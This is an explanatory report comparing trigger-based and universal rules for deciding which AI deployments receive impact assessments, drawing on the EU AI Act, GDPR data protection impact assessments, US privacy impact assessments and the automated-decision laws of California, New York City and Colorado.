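# Deciding Which AI Deployments Get Scrutiny: Trigger Criteria or Universal Coverage

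## The decision and its two basic answers

Regulators, government departments and large companies oversee hundreds or thousands of AI systems, and few have the staff to study each one closely, so they need a rule for choosing. Some rules require close examination only for systems that meet at least one condition set in advance, such as handling medical records or helping decide who gets a loan. Other rules require it for every system. The EU's AI Act and the US government's rules for its own AI both rely mainly on conditions.

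The decision about scrutiny is made for each deployment, meaning one AI system put to one use by one organisation. If a city council uses a chatbot both to answer residents' questions and to sort planning applications, that counts as two deployments. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer uses it in its own work. Under the AI Act's wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, one organisation can be both, as when a hospital builds a tool for its own wards.

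A full assessment is a close examination of a deployment's risks and safeguards that takes days or weeks of expert time. It is often an impact assessment, written before the system is used, that analyzes whom the system could harm and what its owner will do about it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Reisman and colleagues proposed the algorithmic version in 2018, modeling it on environmental assessment. Screening is a check, taking minutes or hours, that decides whether a full assessment follows. A trigger is a stated condition that requires a full assessment of any deployment that meets it. Universal coverage is a rule that requires an assessment of every deployment in scope.

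### More deployments than assessors

US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in 2025, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the total at about five times the 2023 figure, though clearer reporting instructions probably explain part of the rise. Agencies marked 445 of the uses as high-impact, the federal label for uses that need extra safeguards. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required safeguard information. A staff shortage may not be the only cause, but staff are certainly scarce. The government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly calling for AI expertise since the start of 2025.

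In the Netherlands, 70 government organisations told auditors that they were using or had used 433 AI systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems. Regulators are also scarce. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that will enforce the AI Act, but *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reported that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 states in March 2026.

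The gap is widest in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. They argue that assessors are scarce because nobody pays for assessments, and that capacity would grow if funders required them. Their organisation, Eticas, does such audits, so they have an interest in this conclusion. If they are right that demand would eventually produce more assessors, the case for triggers is weaker, because it is strongest when the supply of assessors is fixed.

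### Risk stays out of sight until someone looks

If overseers could read a deployment's risk off its label, they would start with the most dangerous and stop when the money ran out. They can't. EU law defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show how hard both are to pin down in advance. In the simplest reading, risk is a sum over possible harms:

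Risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harm E and s(E) is its severity. The probability can be hard to estimate, because doing so may take billions of log entries or the harm may not have happened yet. It also depends on whether one counts per conversation or per year. If a system harms someone in one conversation out of 100,000, the risk per conversation looks negligible, but over 200,000 conversations a year the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^200,000, or about 86%. Severity is also hard to estimate, since a loss of privacy has no obvious monetary value and sometimes leaves no visible trace.

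Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a national child-welfare system in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children for risk, using 280 variables from seven government sources. Eticas audited it in 2019 and 2020 and found that the model in practice detected poverty. The audit report never came out. Nobody could have found that fault from a description of the system, but a description would have been enough for an overseer to see that the system was worth examining, because it scored children from government records on a matter that can lead to a visit from a social worker.

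Such features are proxies, meaning they are easy to observe and stand in for the risk itself. Nearly every trigger consists of one or more proxies, such as personal data, a listed sector, or the computing power used to build a model.

### Two ways to be wrong

Because proxies are imperfect, a trigger flags some sound deployments and misses some flawed ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 deployments, 50 are seriously flawed, meaning they would do serious harm if they ran unchanged. A trigger flags 230 for full assessment.

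| | Seriously flawed (50) | Sound (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Examined (230) | 40 caught: assessors have a chance to fix or stop them | 190 false alarms: expert time goes on systems that did not need it |
| Not examined (770) | 10 missed: the harm reaches people | 760 rightly left alone |

The catch rate is the share of seriously flawed deployments that a trigger or screening flags, in this case 40 of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound deployments that it flags, here 190 of 950, or 20%. Even at these rates, only about one in six full assessments goes to a deployment that needed it, because sound deployments are far more numerous. Both rates are 100% if everything is flagged and zero if nothing is. A looser trigger usually raises both, and raising only the catch rate requires a better proxy.

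The two errors also differ in who notices them. A company that spends three weeks assessing a harmless tool notices the wasted time and complains. A missed deployment goes unnoticed until it hurts someone, and sometimes even afterward. Rule-makers therefore hear much more about false alarms than about misses.

### Which deployments, who decides, how deep

Arguments over triggers and universal coverage tend to run together three questions that a rule-maker can answer separately.

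A rule's scope is the set of deployments it covers, and even a universal rule needs a limit. The US inventory is about as broad as such lists get, but *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), calls it "impracticable" to require a separate report on every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI. Agencies instead certify once a year that such uses exist, and individually report only the high-impact ones.

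Somebody also has to judge whether a deployment meets the trigger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out three options for a similar problem, sorting advanced AI into tiers of access. Developers can assign the tier themselves, which is fast but unverified. Regulators can fix a threshold in law, which has authority but is slow and coarse. Or an independent body can certify the tier, which is the option the paper prefers. Self-classification means that the party that would bear the duty decides whether the trigger is met. Gasiola and colleagues warn that it invites "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever way of measuring risk puts its system in a lower class. The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that public bodies also have an incentive to class their systems as low risk. Universal coverage removes the judgement about the trigger but leaves open who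 examines each deployment. Under the AI Act, providers themselves check most categories of high-risk system against the rules.

"Assess everything" can mean three things, which differ in depth. The lightest is registering every deployment, with a line or a page in a list that records its owner and purpose. The second is screening every deployment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, contains a screening score sheet for AI agents that organisations build for themselves. An agent rates as low risk only if it scores 1 on all twelve dimensions. A 2 on any one dimension raises the rating to medium, and low scores elsewhere cannot offset it. The third and deepest is a full assessment of every deployment.

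Registration, screening and full assessment take very different amounts of staff time. If it takes half an hour to register a deployment, two hours to screen it and ten working days to assess it fully, then registering the 3,611 federal uses would occupy about one person for a year, at 1,600 working hours a year. Screening them would occupy between four and five people, and fully assessing them about 180, which is more than the number of AI jobs the government had advertised since the start of 2025.

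An organisation can also review AI deployments at more than one depth. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release and ran more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

### Four test deployments

Triggers are easier to compare on fixed cases. These four are invented, but ordinary.

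1. The applicant ranker. An employer buys software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and a recruiter interviews the people near the top. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI.
2. The bed forecaster. A hospital's own analysts build a model that predicts next week's demand for beds from daily totals of admissions and discharges. No patient's record goes in, and no decision about a named patient comes out. If it forecasts badly in a flu winter, though, patients wait on trolleys.
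3. The benefits chatbot. Staff at a benefits office draft decisions on claims with a general chatbot, and a caseworker reads and signs each one. The provider's instructions and sales material never mention benefits. In another office the same product drafts party invitations.
4. The coding agent. A software company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps by itself, change code and run commands on the live systems its customers depend on. It ranks nobody and refuses nobody anything, but it could delete a database. Microsoft's report puts the risk of agents down largely to their access and permissions and to how their actions chain together, and a deployer can change permissions in minutes.

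### Tiers, rights and the critics of both

Legislators in the EU chose tiers. The European Commission reasons that most AI systems pose little or no risk, so the heavy duties should fall on the few that do. Before the law was adopted, some participants in the debate feared that even this would cover too many systems. They wanted high-risk status to be "the exception rather than the rule", a phrase that Access Now, a digital rights organisation, quoted and rejected. Civil society groups wanted broader coverage. ECNL, for example, wanted a human rights impact assessment to be the starting point for regulating any AI system. Some scholars criticise the tiers without asking for identical duties for every system. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) takes up the criticism that classifying a system by its intended use may settle the balance between rights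 and interests in advance, and proposes estimating risk from concrete scenarios. A book chapter, *The European Union's AI Act*, objects that the law gives providers critical regulatory tasks without adequate oversight, a complaint that would also apply to a universal duty of self-assessment.

The fullest statement of the case against tiers is Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (2021), published two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. A risk-based rule weighs danger to people against the interests of companies, and Access Now holds that rights should not be weighed this way because they apply whether the danger is large or small. It also argues that companies assessing their own risks have reason to play them down, that dangerous systems wrongly classed as low-risk escape oversight, and that systems with trivial-looking tasks can do harm,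 as when software that guesses gender from a face misgenders trans people. Access Now therefore wanted a mandatory human rights impact assessment "for all applications in all domains", with the burden of proof on whoever develops or deploys the system, and outright bans on some uses.

The claim about rights does not by itself settle how assessors should use their time. Tax law binds everyone, for example, but the tax office audits only some taxpayers. Similarly, Access Now's preferred model, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), imposes duties covering personal data generally but requires a risk assessment only in specific situations, as the article acknowledges. On the other side, Gasiola and colleagues argue that systems have to be sorted somehow unless all of them receive intervention. The practical complaints are harder to answer because they are predictions about missed deployments,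 and the Dutch auditors' finding on incentives supports one of them.

Access Now still gave risk a role, since a risk assessment could determine what happened after an impact assessment was complete. So the two camps disagree less about whether to sort deployments than about when. Legislators sort them by proxies before anyone has examined them, while Access Now wanted a first look at every deployment. Whether that is practical depends on how detailed the first look is. Writing two pages on the bed forecaster takes little work, but spending ten days on it would be hard to defend.

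The demand narrowed once there was a draft law. In August 2021, Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* called the proposal a "workable framework" that needed serious changes, and asked for impact assessments of all high-risk systems. The narrower demand may have been more a tactic than a change of mind. Access Now's *Civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* then asked for a published impact assessment before each high-risk deployment, but a public database entry for every system in use in the public sphere, high-risk or not.

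## Triggering on personal data: the experience of privacy impact assessments

Privacy laws used a proxy to decide which projects get scrutiny before any AI law did. The US E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment (PIA) for systems that handle information about identifiable people. Since 2018, the EU's GDPR has required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for uses of such information, which it calls personal data, when they are likely to be risky. Personal data is an attractive trigger because an organisation usually knows whether a system uses it, and because software that scores or refuses individual people cannot work without it.

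### The European rule

Article 35 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires a controller to carry out a DPIA before it starts any type of processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. These include freedom from discrimination as well as privacy. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which for an AI deployment is normally the deployer.

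A DPIA has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to address them, according to the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017). The Working Party, a body of national regulators, has since become the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). A controller that skips a compulsory DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR's drafters preferred this selective duty to the older duty to notify regulators of all processing, which they called "indiscriminate" in a recital reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 35* page.

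Taken alone, the high-risk test is circular, because the purpose of a DPIA is to find out how high the risk is. The law therefore supplies proxies. Article 35 names three cases that always count as high risk:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, leading to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them;
- large-scale use of criminal records or of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions;
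- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a place open to the public.

National regulators add to these cases. Each must publish a list of the kinds of processing that need a DPIA, and may also publish a list of kinds that do not. Lawyers call the compulsory lists "blacklists", as in the overview *National DPIA blacklists* (2020). Because each regulator writes its own lists, the same deployment can need a DPIA in one member state but not in another.

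Plenty of processing appears on no list. For these cases the Working Party's guidelines, often known by their document number, WP248, set out nine criteria:

1. Evaluation or scoring of people, including prediction of their work performance, health or behaviour.
2. Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.
3. Systematic monitoring.
4. Sensitive or highly personal data, which includes location and financial data as well as the GDPR's own sensitive categories.
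5. Large scale, for which the guidelines give factors but no number.
6. Matching or combining datasets in ways that people would not reasonably expect.
7. Data about vulnerable people, among them children, patients and employees.
8. Innovative use of technology.
9. Processing that prevents people from exercising a right or from using a service or contract.

In most cases, processing that meets two criteria needs a DPIA. Sometimes one is enough, and the Working Party advises controllers who are in doubt to do the DPIA anyway. A hospital's patient record system meets three criteria (sensitive data, vulnerable people, large scale) and needs a DPIA. An online magazine that emails a daily digest to its subscribers meets only one (large scale) and does not need a DPIA. A single doctor's patient files meet two, sensitive data and vulnerable people, but the Working Party classes them as not needing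 a DPIA, following a recital that exempts individual practitioners.

Controllers classify their own projects. If a project meets the criteria but the controller judges that the risk is not high, it must record its reasons and the views of its data protection officer, the employee or contractor who advises it on data protection. The regulator sees a finished DPIA only if it asks for one or if the controller has to consult it because the remaining risk is high. A mistaken decision not to do a DPIA can therefore go unnoticed by the regulator for years.

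The Working Party also lets organisations avoid repeating assessments. One DPIA can cover a set of similar operations, so a railway company can assess the cameras in all its stations together. A software provider can assess its product and share the result with deployers, but each deployer must still assess its own use. This split suits AI products that thousands of organisations buy, since the provider knows the model and only the deployer knows whose data goes in.

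### The American rule and the threshold analysis

The trigger in section 208 of the E-Government Act is simpler because nobody has to judge whether the risk is high. Agencies must write a PIA before they develop or buy information technology that collects, maintains or disseminates personally identifiable information (PII). OMB defines PII as information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or combined with other information linked to that person, and a name or phone number is enough.

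An agency with thousands of systems still has to find out which of them contain PII and what each one needs. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) does this with a short form, the Privacy Threshold Analysis. The department's inspector general dates the requirement to January 2006 (DHS OIG 2007). The DHS Privacy Office's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* form covers pilot projects, data-sharing arrangements and new regulations as well as computer systems.

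DHS OIG's *DHS Privacy Office Needs to Improve Oversight of Department-wide Activities* (2020) describes the department's PIA process. A system's managers work with their agency's privacy officer to fill out a form describing what PII the system collects, from whom, and how they will use it. They send the form to the DHS Privacy Office, which logs it and decides whether a PIA is required. If so, the managers draft the PIA, the department's chief privacy officer approves it, and DHS publishes it unless it is classified. Unlike under the GDPR, a central office decides after this screening whether a full assessment is needed, rather than the unit that wants to run the system.

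In 2006 the DHS Privacy Office was reviewing more than 500 threshold analyses and 171 PIAs, according to Government Executive's *DHS privacy office steps up scrutiny of technology projects* (2006). It had approved and published 44 PIAs between June 2004 and July 2006, and at that pace the 171 under review would have taken about eight years. These counts cover only documents under review at one time, so they don't show what share of threshold analyses led to a PIA. The budget process for 2006 and 2007 gives a better indication. Privacy officials reviewed nearly 100 IT submissions and concluded that 54 PIAs were necessary. If that is typical, screening spared DHS fewer than half of the full assessments it would otherwise have done.

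Government Technology's *DHS Privacy Compliance Progressing but Challenged, According to GAO* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the framework had raised the number and quality of PIAs. The framework had also identified many more affected systems, and GAO expected the resulting workload to be hard to process. Screening first revealed assessments that the law already required but nobody had done. Rule-makers who add a screening step to save expert time should therefore expect demand for that time to rise at first.

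### The four test deployments

The table assumes for the US column that a federal agency runs the system, since section 208 does not bind private companies.

| Deployment | EU rule | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranker | DPIA due: scoring, and a large effect on who gets a job | PIA due |
| Bed forecaster | No DPIA: daily totals are not personal data | No PIA |
| Benefits chatbot | DPIA due: financial or health data, vulnerable claimants, new technology | PIA due |
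| Coding agent | Depends on whether the live systems hold personal data | Depends on the same fact |

Both rules handle the applicant ranker well. A DPIA is also broad enough to address the ranker's main danger, which is unfair treatment of some applicants more than a leak of CVs.

The benefits chatbot shows an advantage of looking at data rather than products. The provider's sales material never mentioned benefits, but the duty still applies because it falls on the office that puts claimants' details into the tool. The office that drafts party invitations with the same product uses only a few names and addresses and would not need a DPIA. The weakness is that an office may not notice when it needs an assessment. The benefits office may have a DPIA for its claims system from before the chatbot arrived. The Working Party regards a new technology as a reason to revisit an assessment, but if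 caseworkers simply start pasting claims into a chat window, there is no formal project to prompt a review.

Whether the coding agent gets a DPIA depends on whether customers' databases contain personal data, not on its permission to change live systems, which is what makes it dangerous. If the databases do contain personal data, the company would probably count two criteria, large scale and innovative technology, and write a DPIA. If the systems only steer conveyor belts in warehouses, neither rule applies, although one wrong command could halt every customer's deliveries.

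The bed forecaster needs no DPIA because it uses only daily totals. If its analysts replaced these with individual patient records to make the forecast more accurate, the model would use sensitive data about vulnerable people and a DPIA would become due, even though the risk of patients waiting on trolleys would fall. The rule is reasonable as privacy law, since patient records deserve protection and analysts gain a reason to do without them, but it can require scrutiny just as other kinds of harm become less likely. It can also miss harm to groups. A model that directs police patrols using only the number of reported crimes per district may hold no personal data, but it still affects the residents of heavily patrolled districts.

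### Why routine processing gets flagged

The American trigger flags routine systems because almost every office system contains names. The European one is more selective, but its criteria are still common features of ordinary work. Payroll meets two of them because it involves employees, whom the Working Party counts as vulnerable, and financial data, which it counts as highly personal. An internal chatbot that answers employees' questions about their remaining holiday also meets two if the employer treats the technology as innovative. The Working Party doesn't say when a technology stops being innovative, so a cautious controller may keep counting this criterion for every AI system, and any one of the other eight then brings the total to two. The commentary site datenschutz notizen warned, based on the text of the criteria rather than a count of assessments, that their ambiguity could lead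 to DPIAs for most processing.

Some arithmetic shows what a counting rule does. Suppose each of the nine criteria applies to a sound deployment with a probability of 15% and to a seriously flawed one with a probability of 40%, independently of the others. If p is that probability, the chance of meeting at least two criteria is

1 − (1 − p)⁹ − 9p(1 − p)⁸

The second term is the chance of meeting none and the third is the chance of meeting exactly one. Changing the number of criteria required gives these results:

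| Criteria required | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 77% |
| Two | 93% | 40% |
| Three | 77% | 14% |

The probabilities are invented, and real criteria are not independent. In the Working Party's example, a national credit rating database meets four criteria, but three of them (scoring people, making automated decisions about them and shutting them out of a contract) largely describe the same feature. This overlap makes the rule less informative than the table suggests. Even so, requiring three criteria instead of two would save a great deal of expert time and miss more of the flawed deployments. The Working Party's advice to do a DPIA in case of doubt shows that it feared missing a flawed deployment more than doing an unnecessary assessment.

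### Missed cases and ignored duties

A dangerous deployment can escape assessment because the trigger does not cover it, as with the bed forecaster, or because the organisation does not carry out the assessment that the trigger requires. A better proxy would fix the first problem, but the second calls for enforcement.

In the best-documented failures at DHS, agencies ignored duties they already had. In September 2023 the inspector general reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Secret Service had broken the department's privacy rules on commercial telemetry data, which is mobile phone location data that companies sell. ICE had no approved PIA for the data, which violated the E-Government Act as well as internal policy, according to FedScoop. Phone location data can be PII even without names, because the definition includes information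 that can be linked to a person, and a phone that spends every night at one address is easy to link. One CBP employee used the data to track coworkers, with no investigation to justify it.

ICE later stopped buying the data. CBP let its contracts expire and said it would follow the inspector general's recommendations if it wanted such data again. CBP had expected to finish a PIA for its past use by the end of March, but none appeared to be listed when FedScoop's *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data* came out. By then, a PIA could only have documented a practice that had ended.

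The inspector general found a similar lapse with cell-site simulators, devices that locate phones by imitating a phone mast. ICE's investigative branch used them without the PIA that DHS policy required, as FEDagent's *ICE HSI, Secret Service Conducted Unlawful Cell Phone Surveillance* reported. The trigger covered these sensitive surveillance tools, as intended, but DHS had no way to notice that the assessment was missing. Three years before the location-data report, the inspector general had warned that the Privacy Office had no controls to ensure that DHS agencies completed and submitted privacy documents.

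We can learn little from these cases about how often the trigger fails to cover harmful systems. An inspector can find required PIAs that were never done by comparing a list of systems with a list of PIAs, but nobody keeps a list of the harmful systems that the rule never covered. A reader who knew only the inspector general's reports would therefore conclude that enforcement was the whole problem.

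Universal coverage would close the gaps in the trigger, but an agency that ignores its duty to assess surveillance tools could ignore a broader duty too. Neglect would be easier to spot, though, because nobody could explain a missing assessment by saying that the trigger did not apply. Threshold analyses offer the same benefit with much less work, since every system that might involve PII should have one on file, but somebody has to check the files.

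### How well organisations do the assessments

Even when an assessment is carried out, it may achieve little. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on PIAs and DPIAs in real organisations. The team searched four databases in November 2023 and found 746 records. Two reviewers screened these without seeing each other's decisions, and 45 studies were kept.

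The complaints in these studies are consistent. Organisations do PIAs as a formality and then set them aside. They start them late, after the design is settled and the money spent, when changes are expensive. They consider risks to the organisation but overlook the people whose data they hold, and some give low priority to risks to their own employees. Assessors, whether staff or consultants, are paid by the people whose project they are judging. Even a good PIA may change nothing if nobody follows up on its recommendations, and one study of Dutch data protection officers found little or no auditing of finished PIAs.

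One finding is that practitioners confuse privacy with security or confidentiality and so misjudge whether they need a PIA. A clinic that guards its records well may conclude that it has no privacy problem, even if it uses the records in ways its patients never expected. Earlier research by Iwaya and others also found few PIAs for mobile health apps, which handle some of the most sensitive data. This suggests that the European criteria, though broad on paper, do not lead to near-universal assessment in practice.

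PIAs also have benefits. Practitioners report that a PIA makes a project team justify the data it collects, gives developers a concrete list of risks to fix, and makes it easier to deal with regulators. When a PIA starts early, the team can still change the design easily. Publishing PIAs also helps outsiders. *DHS privacy assessment reveals scope of Secret Service HELIX surveillance system* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a DHS assessment in August 2026 disclosed that the Secret Service can build facial recognition galleries by hand from photographs it holds, in a system called HELIX. The Secret Service is one of the three agencies that the inspector general had criticised over location data. Without the assessment, the public would probably have learned of the galleries later or not at all.

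The evidence behind both the praise and the complaints is thin. Of the 45 studies, 30 were primary research, 28 used qualitative methods, and only four used surveys. More than a third were experience papers, in which people describe PIAs they have worked on, sometimes at companies such as Nokia or Vodafone that have reason to present their process well. Most of the qualitative studies described their data collection too briefly for a reader to check it. Iwaya and colleagues counted how many studies raised each theme, which does not measure what share of PIAs are perfunctory or late. This literature does not provide the data needed to calculate a catch rate for the privacy trigger.

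According to the review, many organisations skip PIAs when the law does not require them, and some that are required to write them do so to appear legitimate and change as little as possible. Extending the duty to every deployment would reduce the number of skipped assessments but probably increase the number of empty ones, because more of them would concern projects in which the team sees no risk.

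### The proposal for EU-wide lists

In 2017 the Working Party hoped for common European lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed legislation to create them in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes the package as technical changes that cut compliance costs without lowering protection. The common lists become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt them. Until then, the national lists stand.

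The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), adopted for public consultation in March 2026, could make assessments from different countries easier to compare, but it does not determine who has to complete one.

Common lists would mean that a deployment no longer needs a DPIA on one side of a border but not the other, and a good list of exemptions could remove many false alarms, such as payroll. No list would bring in the bed forecaster, because the GDPR applies only to personal data. The Commission's plan to revisit the definition of personal data, in the same package, could therefore matter more than the lists, because a narrower definition would take some deployments out of the trigger's reach even if every list stayed the same.

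## Triggering on how far the system makes the decision

Some triggers depend on how much of a decision the software makes and how much a person adds, rather than on whether the system uses personal data. The reasoning is that a score harms nobody until somebody acts on it, and that a person who checks each case can catch mistakes before they affect the applicant or patient. A rule-maker with few assessors can then concentrate on the systems that run with the least supervision.

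Four laws of this kind impose different duties. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts the decision itself. California requires notices, opt-outs and a risk assessment, New York City requires an outside bias audit, and Colorado will require notices and, on request, human review. Under all four, the duties don't apply if the software plays a small enough part in the decision, and each law sets that threshold in a few words.

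### Four wordings, from narrow to wide

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Read literally, "solely" excludes any decision in which a person plays even a small part. If a bank employee glances at each refusal before it goes out, the bank can argue that the decision was not based solely on automated processing.

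The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read the article more broadly in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies the figure to banks. Someone who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists the article's three conditions: a decision about an individual, solely automated processing, and legal or similarly significant effects. The dispute was over whether a score is a decision, since everyone accepted that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically and that refusing credit was serious enough.

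The EU Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's credit score is itself an automated decision when a bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's account that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Their main reason, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, was that treating the score as a "preparatory act" would leave a gap in legal protection. The bank would not know how the score was produced, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not count as having made a decision. Since the ruling, the legal duties for automated decisions can fall on the company that produces the score, depending on how lenders use it in practice. An overseer therefore needs evidence of that use, such as how often the bank lends to people with poor scores.

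California's privacy regulator adopted its rules on automated decisionmaking technology in July 2025. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes them as covering technology used to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". The rules define the second phrase as making a decision "without human involvement", so it is closer to "solely" than it sounds. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who merely clicks "confirm" does not count. If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the tool falls outside the definition, even if the reviewer follows its output every time.

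The agency's earlier *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, for example by producing output that served as "a key factor" for the person deciding. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency explains that it narrowed the definition to focus on "a higher-risk use of ADMT at this time" and to make the rules simpler for businesses, and that it may return to the question. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, welcomed the change because neither businesses nor regulators would have to judge degrees of assistance. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, the projected ten-year cost of the whole package fell from $10 billion to $4.8 billion after the final changes. The narrower definition was only one of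 those changes, and its share of the saving is unknown.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when they screen job candidates or choose staff for promotion. The word "assist" brings in tools that leave the final choice to a person. The city department that enforces the law then narrowed the law's coverage with rules that count a tool as substantially assisting only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. A tool's score that makes up 40% of the total is therefore covered if interviews and references count for 30% each, but not if an interview counts for 60%.

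Colorado's 2024 AI Act used the widest wording of the four. It applied to AI that makes, or is a "substantial factor" in making, important decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The Act never took effect, because the governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before its June 30 start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that "materially influence[s]" such a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law applies even if a person makes every final decision. It starts on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes.

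The new law keeps a wide trigger but drops the 2024 Act's impact assessments. Deployers must give notice, keep records for three years, explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. A wide trigger is less burdensome when the duties it imposes are this light. The US federal test, whether AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision, is around the middle of the range. Canada's directive for federal departments is near the wide end because it also covers systems that only assist an official.

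For example, an employer might buy software that gives each job applicant a score from 0 to 100.

| How the employer uses the score | GDPR: "based solely on" | California: "substantially replace" | New York City: "substantially assist or replace" | Colorado: "materially influence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects everyone below 60 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter confirms each rejection without opening the CV | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
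| A trained recruiter reads every CV, but the score counts most | Arguable since SCHUFA | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A trained recruiter reads every CV, and the score is one of five equal factors | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it affects outcomes |

The software is identical in all four rows, so nobody can tell from the product whether the trigger applies. An employer could move from the third row to the fourth by rewriting an internal guide for recruiters. The columns aren't strictly ordered, since after the SCHUFA ruling "solely" may cover some uses that California's wording leaves out.

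### What happened in New York

New York's law has the longest record of the three American ones. It took effect in July 2023, after two rounds of public comment and two delays. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50% of men and 35% of women are selected, the ratio for women is 0.7. US discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city sets no minimum. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

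Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging their answer. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, points out that two employers can use the same model and have different legal duties, so a job seeker may find an audit at one company but not at the other. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found only five companies with public audits by September 2023 and reported that others had shelved theirs after the final rules came out, on the ground that people were sufficiently involved. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips states that the law doesn't cover employers as long as human managers keep the predominant role.

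Wright and colleagues measured the result in autumn 2023. They took a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. They trained 155 students to search each company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might. The team checked the students' findings and confirmed a public audit for 18 employers and a public notice for 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had a public audit and 12 had a public notice.

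The team argues that these numbers prove neither mass evasion nor compliance. An employer without a public audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply to its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it keeps private. It may have emailed its notices, or posted the documents somewhere that a job seeker would not find in half an hour. Some of these situations are lawful and some are not, and an outsider can't tell which one applies. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply openly but cannot say what share of the covered employers they represent, a problem the paper calls "null compliance."

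Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for New York jobs, so the law may have had some effect that audits would not record. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that arrive after an application. Neither limitation explains why so few of the employers that replied thought the law covered them.

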